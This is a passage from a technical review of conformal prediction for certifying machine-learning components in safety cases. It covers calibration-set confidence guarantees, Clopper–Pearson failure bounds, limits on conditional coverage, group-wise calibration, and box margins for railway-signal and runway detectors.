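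If n is too small, even j = 0 does not give the required confidence. With j = 0, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and the probability that coverage is below 90% is 0.9^n. This is 0.052 for 28 examples and 0.047 for 29, so 90% coverage with 95% confidence requires at least 29 examples, while the average guarantee requires only 9.

| Calibration examples | Position of threshold for 90% on average | Position for 90% with 95% confidence | Average coverage with the higher threshold |
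|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27th | 29th | 96.7% |
| 99 | 90th | 95th | 95.0% |
| 999 | 900th | 915th | 91.5% |

Claiming 90% coverage with 95% confidence requires a much larger threshold with 29 examples, but only a slightly larger one with 999. The engineers' 19 measurements are too few to support that claim. If they use their largest error, 14.0 metres, as the threshold, they can claim 90% coverage with 86% confidence. If they keep the threshold of 9.0 metres, they can claim 90% coverage with only 58% confidence, or 77% coverage with 95% confidence.

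Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which requires no binomial probabilities:

E ≥ α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

This bound is easy to compute but conservative. For α = 0.1, 999 examples and 95% confidence, it guarantees coverage of 86.1%, while the exact condition guarantees 88.4%. A computer can calculate the exact condition, so there is little reason to use the bound. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new arguments for the same kind of result, that with high probability split conformal methods come near the desired coverage for the calibration data in hand.

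The idea is much older than conformal prediction. Vovk traces it to tolerance regions, which the statistician Samuel Wilks studied in 1941. A tolerance region is constructed to contain a stated proportion of future measurements with a stated confidence. Split conformal prediction in effect applies Wilks's method to the scores. This connection may help with an assessor who knows tolerance limits from other areas of engineering.

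Kladny and colleagues consider the two-level guarantee useful only for very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for a 90% target, where 99 examples are enough if sets that cover 95% on average are acceptable. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica lists among common misconceptions the belief that conformal prediction can only offer an average over calibration sets and test cases.

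Their pessimism is more justified when misses must be rare. Reaching 95% confidence requires at least about 3/E calibration examples, where E is the allowed miss rate. This is roughly three times the minimum for the average guarantee. It comes to 299 examples for 99% coverage, 2,995 for 99.9%, and about three million for a miss rate of one in a million.

Split conformal prediction needs only a different choice of threshold to have this property. Vovk left open whether full conformal prediction has it, and later work proved that some other conformal methods cannot guarantee it without further assumptions. This gives a certifier another reason to prefer the split version.

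### The same rule for aircraft data

In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) arrived at a similar rule from work in aeronautical engineering. They work with surrogate models, which are learned models that quickly approximate slow physical simulations. One example is a network that predicts the stress at each point of an aircraft. Its errors differ between regions of the aircraft, so an engineer may want to calibrate each region separately. Even a large data set can then have only a few dozen examples for some regions.

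One example uses 100 calibration examples and a target of 90%. By the standard theorem, the average coverage is between 90% and 91%. Yet about 46% of the predictors have coverage below 90%, and about 10% have coverage below 86% (the exact Beta probabilities are 45% and 9%). In a simulation of 10,000 calibrations with artificial errors, the coverages followed the Beta distribution closely.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues' remedy is to have the user specify a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence instead of an average coverage. A program then searches for the lowest threshold that satisfies both. With 100 examples, a minimum of 90% and 95% confidence, the threshold is the 96th smallest score, whereas the standard method uses the 91st. They suggest lowering either the minimum or the confidence if the resulting intervals are too wide to be informative, and they leave that judgement to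 each application.

They present this guarantee as new, but it is essentially Vovk's, and they do not cite his paper. They add software that works alongside common conformal libraries, and two calculations. The first gives the minimum coverage one can claim for an existing predictor at a given confidence. The second gives the number of examples to collect before calibrating, which is useful when each example requires an expensive simulation or test.

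The paper's equation for finding the threshold sets the chance that coverage falls below the minimum to 1−α. It should be α, which the paper defines as one minus the confidence. With α = 0.05, a programmer who followed the equation literally would get a predictor that falls short of the minimum about 95% of the time. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's formula for existing predictors has the correct value.

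### Picking the best of several predictors

The confidence level applies to one predictor that the engineers chose before they saw the calibration scores. If they instead calibrate 20 candidate networks at 95% confidence and keep the one with the narrowest intervals, they favour networks whose coverage falls short, because a threshold that is too low by chance also makes intervals narrow.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, demonstrated the effect with a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They ran each of 20 plans 30 times, computed an upper bound on each plan's cost that should hold at least 80% of the time, and selected the plan with the lowest bound. Over 500 repetitions, the selected plan's bound held less than 80% of the time. Once they corrected for the number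 of plans, it held at least 80% of the time.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidate networks, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the smallest calibration set for 90% coverage grows from 29 to 57. The increase is modest, but the engineers must count every candidate they tried. A safety case that includes a confidence level should also include the number of models, scores and thresholds the developers tried on the same calibration data.

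### Bounding a failure probability

Safety engineers often ask a simpler question than conformal prediction answers. They have a finished system, have run it n times, have seen it fail k times, and want an upper limit on its failure probability b. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a method for this in 1934. The one-sided version takes as its limit

the largest b for which P(at most k failures in n trials, each with probability b) ≥ δ

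If the true failure probability were above this limit, the chance of seeing so few failures would be less than δ. If the trials are independent, the limit is therefore too low in at most a fraction δ of experiments, for any n.

Several recent papers on robots and vehicles derived such limits from conformal prediction instead. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, studied three simulated cars that must avoid one another. A neural network had marked a region of starting states as safe. They sampled 3,684,118 states from this region, and 731 led to a collision in simulation. They concluded with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region is safe. Vincent and colleagues give a general bound of the same form for robots.

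In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that these papers misuse Vovk's theorem. The theorem concerns how often a prediction set contains the next outcome, and they say it gives no information about b. They show this with a calibration set of two runs.

If a safe run scores 0 and an unsafe run scores 1, conformal prediction can use two calibration runs to produce a set of possible scores for a third run. The set includes every score whose p-value is above α. A score's p-value is the number of calibration scores at least as large as it, plus one, all divided by three. For "safe", this is always 3/3, so the set always includes "safe". For "unsafe", it is 1/3, 2/3 or 3/3 if none, one or both of the calibration runs were unsafe, respectively. With α = 2/3, the set therefore includes "unsafe" only if both calibration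 runs were unsafe.

By Vovk's theorem, the coverage is then at least 1−E with at least E² confidence. If E = 0.9, the theorem guarantees coverage of at least 10% with at least 81% confidence. Suppose the system is terrible, with b = 0.95. In 90.25% of experiments (0.95²), both runs are unsafe, so the set contains both outcomes and its coverage is 100%. In the other 9.75%, the set contains only "safe" and its coverage is 5%. The guarantee holds, since 90.25% is more than 81%, but only because the set so often contains every possible outcome.

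Now suppose one run was safe and the other unsafe, so the set contains only "safe". Here b is 0.95, but an engineer might reason that this set has coverage of at least 10% with 81% confidence, and therefore that b is at most 0.9 with 81% confidence. That conclusion would be false every time the set contained only "safe". Coppola and Mazo conclude that this reasoning cannot produce a valid confidence interval for b, and recommend Clopper–Pearson or a similar method.

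The example proves less than that. After one failure in two runs, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit at 81% confidence is also 0.9, because the probability of at most one failure is then 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If b is 0.95, this limit is false too. The method still meets its 81% confidence level in the same way as the conformal predictor, by giving the trivial limit of 1 after two failures, which happens 90.25% of the time. Any confidence interval can be wrong for the data in hand, and the confidence level only limits how often this happens.

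Their objection about the order of events is stronger. Vovk's theorem requires the engineer to choose α before seeing the calibration data. Lin and Bansal set it to (k+1)/(N+1) after observing k failures in N samples, which the theorem does not cover. This choice also leads them to state that the safe fraction of the region follows a Beta distribution with parameters N−k and k+1. But the safe fraction is a fixed number for a given region and controller. The Beta result describes how coverage varies between calibration sets when the position of the threshold is fixed in advance, so it does not give a distribution for the safe fraction once the failures have been counted.

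The limits nevertheless appear to be sound. Lin and Bansal get their safety level by solving an inequality that gives exactly the Clopper–Pearson limit, which they also derive from a theory of optimisation with random samples. Vincent and colleagues use the same formula and call it analogous to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. Coppola and Mazo dispute that conformal prediction reduces to that interval, but the formula is valid without conformal prediction. A safety case could keep the 99.979% figure as a statement about the simulation, and should cite Clopper and Pearson for it. Neither group appears to have published a reply.

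Vovk had already described the relation between the two methods in 2012. The bound for a conformal predictor has nearly the same form as the bound from a held-out test, but it uses the approximate number of errors expected at level α instead of the number observed. Conformal prediction completes a predictor by setting a threshold so that it will reach a target, while Clopper–Pearson evaluates a predictor that is already complete.

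An assessor can use both. The manufacturer calibrates the predictor. The assessor then tests it on labelled images that the manufacturer has never seen, counts the prediction sets that do not contain the true label, and computes the Clopper–Pearson limit on the miss rate, as Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues also recommend. This check does not depend on how the manufacturer calibrated the predictor or how many candidates it tried.

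The test needs enough images. With 99 test images, the assessor can accept a claim of 90% coverage at 95% confidence if there are at most 4 misses, but a predictor with a true coverage of 95% would pass only 44% of the time. With 999 images, the limit is 84 misses, and the same predictor would almost always pass.

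## Why coverage cannot be guaranteed for every input

Suppose 90% of a train's camera frames come from daytime and 10% from night. If the prediction sets contain the truth in 97% of day frames and 27% of night frames, overall coverage is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%. The detector meets a 90% target even though it misses the truth in most night frames. Choosing the threshold for a stated confidence would not reveal this, because that guarantee also applies to day and night frames combined.

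A hazard analysis lists the situations in which a failure could cause harm, and night running would be one of them. High daytime coverage doesn't help a train that runs only at night, and its prediction sets would miss the truth about seven times in ten. The misses would also fall on the same journeys, one signal after another.

The analyst would therefore like a guarantee on input-conditional coverage, which for an input x is

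p(x) = P(the set contains the true answer, given that the input is x)

Ideally p(x) would be at least 1 − α for every x. Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can promise this.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that a method that guarantees coverage for every input, under any data distribution, must output intervals of unlimited length at essentially every input that never recurs exactly. Vovk proved a version that also applies to labels. For a numerical answer, such as the distance to a signal, the interval is infinitely long with a probability of at least 1 − α. For a choice among labels, each label must be in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α, so with ten labels and α = 0.1 the set holds at least nine labels on average. A program that ignores the image and returns all ten labels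 90% of the time, and none otherwise, achieves the same 90% coverage with an average of nine labels.

The proof relies on how little a finite sample reveals about rare inputs. Suppose the engineers have 999 calibration images, and their method outputs intervals no longer than 50 metres. Take a narrow kind of image that makes up one frame in a million. There is a 99.9% chance that the calibration set contains none of these. Now suppose a second world is identical except that the true distance for this kind of image could be anywhere in an enormous range. The calibration data almost always look the same in both worlds, so the method outputs the same short intervals, which nearly always miss the true distance in the second world. A guarantee for every input has to hold in both worlds, so the method must output enormous intervals for these images in the first world too. The range can be as large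 as we like, so no finite length is enough, and the argument works for almost any kind of image.

The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur exactly. If a component's input is one of four switch positions, engineers can collect many examples of each position and calibrate each position separately. This is not practical for individual camera frames, because they almost never repeat.

Another approach is to make assumptions about the data. Lei and Wasserman show that if the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input, a suitable method approaches the right coverage for every input as the data grow. This result holds only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing for the 999 images available. A safety case would also have to justify the smoothness assumption, which is hard for images because changing a small patch of pixels can turn a red signal into a yellow one.

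### Protecting every subgroup above a certain size

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider a weaker target, which requires coverage of at least 1 − α in every subgroup of inputs with probability at least δ, but not in rarer ones.

Running ordinary conformal prediction with a target of 1 − αδ keeps the miss rate at or below α in any subgroup that makes up at least a fraction δ of inputs. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the target is 99.9%, so the probability of a miss is at most 0.001. The probability that an input belongs to a given subgroup and is also a miss can't be higher than that. If the subgroup makes up at least 1% of inputs, its miss rate is therefore at most 0.001/0.01, or 10%.

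Raising coverage from 90% to 99.9% requires wider intervals and more calibration data. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations on either side of the estimate and a 99.9% interval extends 3.29, so every interval doubles in width. The intervals widen by more if extreme errors are more common than under a bell curve. The smallest usable calibration set grows from 9 examples to 999.

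Barber and colleagues' main theorem is that no method can do much better. Let L(t) be the shortest average length that achieves overall coverage t for someone who knows the true distribution. If inputs never recur exactly, any method that protects all these subgroups has an average length of at least

the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of (1−α)/(1−cα) × L(1−cαδ)

Setting c = 1 gives L(1−αδ), the length from the simple approach. Smaller values of c allow methods that sometimes output an empty set at random, which reduces the length very little. For normally distributed errors with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the minimum length is within half a percent of L(0.999).

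Protecting only subgroups with a simple shape, such as all inputs on one side of a flat boundary, doesn't avoid the problem when inputs are large. Barber and colleagues prove this for inputs of at least 2n+1 numbers, where n is the number of labelled examples, if the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data, as conformal guarantees do. With 1,000 examples the threshold is 2,001 numbers, and a colour image of 26 by 26 pixels has 2,028. Engineers therefore have to define the subgroups by a few features, such as the time of day, rather than by raw pixels.

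By the same arithmetic, an ordinary coverage guarantee implies little about individual inputs. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) proves that for any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs has coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With α = 0.1, at least 80% of inputs have coverage of at least 50%, but for 90% of inputs the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. With α = 0.001, at least 99% of inputs have coverage of at least 90%.

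### Calibrating named groups separately

If the engineers can name the groups that matter, they can guarantee coverage within each one. A group such as "night" has a positive probability, so examples of it accumulate, and the engineers can calibrate on those examples alone. In this method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, each calibration example belongs to exactly one group. Each group has its own threshold, computed from its own sorted scores, and a new input gets the threshold of its group. The ranking argument then applies within each group, so coverage is at least 1 − α in every one.

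When coverage is guaranteed separately for day and night frames, the calibration set does not need the same mix of the two as the data seen in service, because each guarantee requires exchangeability only within its own group. Engineers can therefore film extra night runs for calibration. If the share of night frames rises in winter, coverage in each group does not change, provided that the frames in each group are still like those in the calibration set.

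Groups can also be defined by the true answer. Each label then has its own threshold, so to decide whether "red" belongs in the set, the method compares that label's score with a threshold calibrated only on red signals. Vovk tested this on the spam filter described earlier, with a permitted error rate of 5%. With a single threshold, the average error rate was 3.64% for genuine email and 9.06% for spam. With a threshold for each class, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%, and the share of messages that received both labels rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. The permitted error rate can also differ between classes, so a railway could allow fewer misses for red signals than for green ones.

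The main drawback of guaranteeing coverage for each group is the amount of data it requires. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light, and open track or tunnel make 24 groups. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 examples, which means about 2,400 in total. If one combination appears in only one frame in 1,000, engineers who film at random need about 100,000 frames to find 100 examples of it. The minimum for 90% coverage with 95% confidence is 29 examples per group, but with 24 independent groups of that size, there is a 69% chance that at least one has less than 90% coverage. Under the Bonferroni correction, 95% confidence in all 24 at once requires 59 examples per group.

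In practice, separate calibration has worked poorly for small groups. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of injuries in road crashes, cites work by Rafe and Das on social surveys in which separate calibration worsened the trade-off between fairness and the size of the prediction sets. The groups had between 32 and 355 observations, and Rafe and Das attributed the problem to the small groups. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), which studies predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses, a single threshold gave too little coverage in 44% of high-risk subgroups, while separate calibration within each fold of the data gave too little in 71%. In one rare group, the interval shrank to a fifth of the usual width and missed the outcomes of the patients it was meant to cover.

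Chance alone could explain the 44%, since almost half of correctly calibrated predictors fall below their target, but it less easily explains the 71%. The split conformal rule returns an unlimited interval when a group has too few examples, so a collapsed interval suggests that the procedure did not follow the rule or that the group's data were not exchangeable.

Calibrating separately for each condition also cannot improve the detector itself. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used conformal risk control to set the confidence threshold of a road-scene detector so that it would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. Thresholds calibrated for the night conditions brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.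 On a second set of images, showing fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds kept the miss rate near 19% in every condition, with at most 6.2 false alarms per image, while with a single threshold the detector missed 25% in fog.

Choosing the right threshold also requires identifying the current condition. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone, and their estimators failed to isolate fog. If a classifier assigns the groups, the coverage guarantee for fog applies to the frames it labels foggy. Foggy frames that it labels clear get the clear-weather threshold, and no theorem limits the miss rate on them. A clock or a track map is a safer source where it can supply the group.

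### Overlapping groups and reweightings

A frame can be both "night" and "rain", but Mondrian calibration requires groups that do not overlap, so the number of groups multiplies with every new attribute. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a way to protect overlapping groups together. They start from the condition

E[ f(X) × (hit − (1−α)) ] = 0

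where E is the average over inputs and calibration sets, "hit" is 1 if the set contains the truth and 0 if not, and f gives each input a weight. If f is 1 for every input, the condition is ordinary marginal coverage. If f is 1 at night and 0 by day, it requires a coverage of 1 − α at night. Requiring the condition for every possible f is the same as requiring the right coverage at every input, which is impossible. Gibbs and colleagues instead let the user choose a limited family of weights.

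Their method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the input, such as

g(x) = a + b × (1 if night) + c × (1 if rain)

The method fits a, b and c to the calibration scores by minimising the pinball loss, as in quantile regression. For each candidate answer, it also includes the new input in the fit with a trial score, so that the new input is treated the same way as the calibration inputs. It keeps the answer if the trial score is at most the fitted threshold.

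The proof uses the fact that at the minimum, a small change in the threshold leaves the total loss unchanged. Raising the threshold slightly in proportion to f adds α × f(x) to the loss for each hit and removes (1−α) × f(x) for each miss. These changes cancel, so the sum of f(x) × (hit − (1−α)) over all n+1 examples is zero. The new example is exchangeable with the others, so the expected value of its term in the sum is also zero. Scores exactly on the threshold count as hits, which can only raise the coverage.

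For groups, coverage is therefore at least 1 − α in each one. If the scores are continuous, the excess is at most

(number of groups) / ((n+1) × probability of the group)

With 999 examples and five groups, a group that makes up 10% of inputs has coverage between 90% and 95%. For a group that makes up 1%, the formula allows coverage up to 50 percentage points above 90%, so it sets no useful upper limit. The method guarantees coverage for night and for rain, but it guarantees coverage for rainy nights only if the user adds a term for them.

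The weights can also take values other than 0 and 1. For example, they can rise gradually with a camera's age. The guarantee then also holds if older cameras become more common in service in proportion to those weights.

Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on microscope images of cells, in which a network had to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. The images came from 51 experiments, and small differences in how the laboratory ran them affected the images. Because the experiment behind a new image is unknown, the researchers trained a second model to estimate which experiment each image resembled, and used its outputs as the features in g(x). With a single threshold, coverage varied widely between experiments and cell types, while their method brought it close to 90% in all of them.

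Using a larger family of weights can widen the intervals and make coverage less even, as happened when Gibbs and colleagues added irrelevant features in a simulation. Once the family has as many free coefficients as there are examples, the fitted threshold can pass through every score and the method outputs every possible answer, as expected from the impossibility theorems.

The method of Gibbs and colleagues has two further drawbacks for certification. First, its guarantee averages over calibration sets, and they do not prove a version for the one predictor actually built. Second, the threshold has to come from a fit that includes each new input, so instead of a fixed number, an assessor would have to approve a calculation that runs on the train. The calculation is fast because it updates an existing fit, but it adds software that must be verified.

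### Hazards nobody named

The user chooses the groups or weights, and the mathematics does not determine which ones matter. In a safety case, the developers make this choice, presumably using the hazard analysis, and the assessor must judge whether the list is complete. The developers have to fix the list before they look at the calibration scores. Gibbs and colleagues think small later adjustments are probably harmless, but their theorem does not cover them.

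In another of their experiments, coverage missed the target for groups that were not on the list. They predicted violent crime rates in American communities and assumed that the user cared about racial make-up but not about age or income. When communities were weighted by their share of each of four racial groups, coverage was close to the 90% target. It was too low for older communities and too high for those with high incomes. But the method also estimated these deviations, and the estimates closely matched the coverage measured on test data.

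The groups with higher error rates are not always the ones one would expect. In Vovk's spam experiment, the error rate was 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for messages with many, even though dollar signs are more common in spam and spam had more errors than genuine email.

If nobody has specified a condition in advance, only the overall coverage guarantee holds. At 90% overall coverage, a condition that makes up a tenth of all inputs could have no coverage at all. Lowering the overall α is the only way to protect every condition above a given size without specifying each one, but it enlarges the prediction sets by an amount that Barber and colleagues calculated.

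Software can also search for groups. Gibbs and colleagues' learned features do something like this, and *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (2026) proposes finding groups without labels to reduce regional gaps in coverage. Such a search may find a camera fault or a type of background that no engineer would have listed. But it cannot find a hazard absent from the data, and a group with three examples is too small for calibration even if the software finds it.

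### Measuring how coverage varies

Because nobody can guarantee coverage at every input, an assessor will want to measure how much it varies. The usual approach divides the test data into clusters and averages the gap between each cluster's coverage and the target. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) replaces the clusters with a separate classifier that predicts from the input whether the prediction set will contain the truth. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can beat a constant guess of 90%, so a classifier that does beat it shows that coverage differs from 90% in some region.

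Their recommended measure, L₁-ERT, estimates the average distance between p(x) and the target. The classifier marks each test input as having coverage above or below 90%. Where it marks "above", a hit adds 0.1 to the score and a miss subtracts 0.9. Where it marks "below", the signs are reversed. The measure is the average score over all test inputs, and the researchers score each input with a classifier that was not trained on it.

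In the day and night example, a classifier that separates the two perfectly scores an average of 0.07 by day and 0.63 by night. The overall average is 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.63 = 0.126, which matches the true average deviation of 12.6 percentage points. A worse classifier would score lower on average, so a high value is good evidence of uneven coverage, but a low value may only mean the classifier was weak.

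Braun and colleagues compared measures on simulated data with eight input features, only one of which affected the spread of the answers. One predictor used intervals of constant width, and the other used the true distribution to get 90% coverage everywhere. The table gives the results from 1,500 test examples.

| Measure | Constant-width intervals | Correct coverage everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| True average deviation | 0.098 | 0 |
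| L₁-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Average gap between clusters and target | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Coverage in the worst slice of inputs | 74% | 79% |

Measuring coverage by cluster hid the problem almost completely, because the clusters mixed inputs with high and low coverage. The worst-slice measure flagged both predictors, because a search through many slices of a small test set will find one where coverage is low by chance. An assessor could have accepted the first predictor by relying on the clusters, or rejected the second by relying on the worst-slice measure.

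All of Braun and colleagues' experiments used tables of numbers. For images, they recommend a strong image classifier, or a standard classifier applied to features from a neural network, but they did not test this. They also compared conformal methods on 12 regression datasets. The methods designed for even coverage had the smallest deviations, though more even coverage often came with larger prediction sets.

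Colombo proposes the variance of p(x) as a measure, because it leads to a stronger bound. If the variance is V, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs has coverage of at least

1 − α − √(V(1−δ)/δ)

On four standard datasets with α = 0.05, the estimates of V ranged from 0.007 to 0.015. If these estimates are accurate, 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 58% to 70%, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% from the bound that ignores the variance.

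Colombo estimates p(x), the coverage at input x, from the hits and misses of a few similar examples, with the number of examples equal to the logarithm of the sample size. These estimates are probably mostly noise. With eight neighbours, chance alone produces a variance of about 0.006 even if coverage is exactly 95% everywhere. The noise makes the bound more cautious than necessary, but it also makes the measure poor at distinguishing between methods. Colombo's proof for estimated variances requires a limit on the error in each estimate of p(x). If that error can be as large as 0.1, the bound for 90% of inputs falls below zero.

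Rare conditions also have little effect on any average over inputs. If fog at night makes up one frame in 1,000 and its coverage is zero, it adds only 0.0009 to L₁-ERT. To check such a condition, the assessor needs test images of it. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) separates two sampling errors in such a test, one from the calibration set and one from the subgroup's own test set. The first does not affect a test of the finished predictor, because its threshold is already fixed. The assessor can then apply the Clopper–Pearson limit to that condition alone, and needs at least 29 independent images of fog at night to accept a claim of 90% coverage there with 95% confidence.

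## Tests on railway signals, runways and road scenes

In most tests of conformal methods on camera images, researchers randomly split a labelled collection of images, calibrate on one part and measure coverage on the other. The random split makes the two parts exchangeable whatever the images show, so the theorem already implies coverage near the target. Finding such coverage mainly confirms that the code works, and it cannot show what would happen at new sites or in new weather. The tests are more useful for measuring what the theorem does not determine, such as how large the boxes have to be and what happens to objects that the detector misses.

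### Adding margins to a box

A detector describes a box by the pixel positions of its four edges. During calibration, the error for each edge is the number of pixels by which the true box extends past the predicted edge. The error is negative if the predicted edge lies outside the true box.

Suppose the detector draws a box 20 pixels wide and 50 high around a distant signal. The true box extends past it by 2 pixels on the left, 10 at the top and 1 on the right, but ends 3 pixels inside it at the bottom. The four errors are 2, 10, 1 and −3.

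De Grancey and colleagues applied conformal prediction to pedestrian detection in 2022, calibrating each side of the box separately at a miscoverage level of α/4. With α = 0.1, each side may fail at most 2.5% of the time, so the whole box fails at most 10% of the time. With 99 calibration boxes, the margin for each side is the 98th smallest error on that side. This Bonferroni correction is cautious because it allows for the case where no two sides fail on the same box. In their second railway study, Andéol and colleagues instead used the largest of the four errors as the score, which is 10 pixels in the example. The margin on every side is then the 90th smallest of the 99 scores.

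Margins can be a fixed number of pixels or a proportion of the box. If the calibrated margin is 12 pixels, the box of 20 by 50 pixels becomes 44 by 74, which more than triples its area. A nearby signal with a box of 80 by 200 pixels grows to 104 by 224, which increases its area by 46%. For proportional margins, the engineers divide horizontal errors by the predicted width and vertical errors by the predicted height, so the error of 10 pixels becomes 0.2. If the calibrated margin is 0.25, every box becomes 1.5 times as wide and as high, with 2.25 times the area. The nearby signal then gets an extra 50 pixels above and below. De Grancey and colleagues preferred fixed margins because proportional ones would be too large around a pedestrian close to the car.

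Predicted boxes must be matched to objects before any errors can be computed. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In their first railway study, Andéol and colleagues took each true signal in turn and matched it with the most confident unused predicted box whose IoU with the signal exceeded a set value. They excluded unmatched signals from the calculation.

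The guarantee therefore depends on the pairing rule. A stricter rule excludes badly placed boxes, so the margins are smaller but the guarantee applies to fewer signals. In service there are no true boxes to compare with, so nobody can tell whether the guarantee covers a particular box.

### Matched boxes on railway lines

The second railway study used 3,414 images from 41 videos, taken at least five seconds apart to avoid repeated views of the same signal. Andéol and colleagues tested three detectors already trained on everyday photographs: YOLOv5m, DETR and DiffusionDet. They used 1,914 images for calibration and 1,500 for testing, with a target of 90%.

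The stretch measures how much a box is enlarged and equals the square root of the factor by which its area grows. With fixed margins and the largest-error score, DiffusionDet reached 92% coverage with an average stretch of 1.53, or roughly 2.3 times the area. With the Bonferroni correction, coverage rose to 96% and the stretch to 1.88. A designer who asked for 90% coverage would gain little from this correction, because the largest-error score already exceeded that target with smaller boxes.

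DETR's coverage was 99% even with the largest-error score, which does not use the Bonferroni correction. This may be because the calibration and test images came from different videos. The test images contained 1,974 of the 3,508 signals, or 1.3 per image, which leaves only 0.8 per image for calibration. A random division would almost never be so uneven, although one of the counts may be a misprint. For a later test with retrained detectors, Andéol and colleagues used 1,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The test images contained 1,022 signals, about as many as a random division would give, and DETR's coverage was 95%, which is still rather high. An assessor who sees coverage far from the target should ask how the developers divided the data.

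### Runways and a stricter benchmark

A camera-based landing system first detects the runway and crops the image to the predicted box. A second stage finds the runway's corners in the crop, and a third uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. This calculation becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners, so the crop should contain the whole runway. But a very loose crop makes the corner positions less accurate.

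Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, trained small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 on 11,546 synthetic images from LARD, a collection of runway views with one labelled runway per image. They ran the conformal tests on part of a separate set of 2,315 real and synthetic images, but did not clearly state how many they used for calibration. The target coverage was only 70%, which allows three crops in ten to cut off part of the runway. With the Bonferroni correction, coverage ranged from 73.9% to 77.1%, and the stretch from 1.11 to 1.16. These margins are much smaller than the railway ones, partly because the detectors were better and the target was lower.

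The researchers also proposed a conformal version of mean average precision, the standard benchmark for detectors. To compute average precision, one ranks all predicted boxes by confidence and works down the list. At each step, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is the mean of these areas over object types. A box normally counts as correct if its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold such as 0.5. The conformal version also requires the predicted box to contain the whole true box.

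YOLOv5 scored 96.9% on the standard measure but 0.8% on the conformal version. Fixed margins raised the conformal score to 56.9%. As with the railway boxes, the all-or-nothing criterion exaggerates how bad the original boxes were. When Zouzou and colleagues averaged the score over requirements that a box cover from 80% to 100% of the runway's area, it was 46.9% without margins and 80.7% with them.

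The conformal score is also harder to interpret than coverage. A box that cuts off part of the runway counts as both a false alarm, which lowers precision, and a missed runway, which lowers recall. If coverage is about the same at every confidence level, the score should be close to the square of the coverage. For YOLOv5 with fixed margins, coverage was 77.1%, which gives an estimate of 59.4%. All four combinations of detector and margin scored within three percentage points of their squared coverage. At 90% coverage, the expected score is therefore only about 81%.

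Fixed margins lowered YOLOv5's standard score from 96.9% to 92.7%, while proportional margins lowered it only to 96.2%. The difference is probably due to distant runways, which have small boxes. The fixed margins added about 21 pixels to a box's width and 14 to its height. With these margins added, a box that exactly matched a runway of 60 by 30 pixels has an IoU of 0.50, and a smaller one fails the standard test.

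### Signals with no box at all

A margin can enlarge a box only if the detector has drawn one, so the coverage figure leaves out missed signals. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 signals, and 90% of its enlarged boxes contain the whole signal. Coverage is then 90%, but only 54 of the 100 signals are fully enclosed. A detector can look better in such a test by reporting only the easiest signals, since their boxes need smaller margins.

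Andéol and colleagues also calibrated on whole images, so that missed signals counted. The loss for an image was either the share of its signals not fully inside the enlarged boxes, or the average share of each signal's area left outside them. They then used conformal risk control to choose the smallest margin that kept the average loss at 10% or below. The table gives the stretch with fixed margins, using the largest-error score for matched boxes.

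| Detector | Matched boxes only | All signals, fully enclosed | All signals, by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 1.35 | impossible | impossible |
| DETR | 1.81 | impossible | impossible |
| DiffusionDet | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on signals | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, retrained on signals | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

YOLOv5m had the smallest margins for matched boxes because it predicted few boxes and placed them accurately. When missed signals were counted, the original version could not meet the target because too many images showed a signal but had no predicted box. Such an image has a loss of 1 however wide the margin is. The retrained version met the target, but with a stretch of 13. With the same margin on every side, a 20 by 50 pixel box with that stretch would measure about 400 by 430 pixels in a 1,280 by 720 image. Such a box may well contain a signal that the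 detector missed, but it would hardly help a later stage read the signal.

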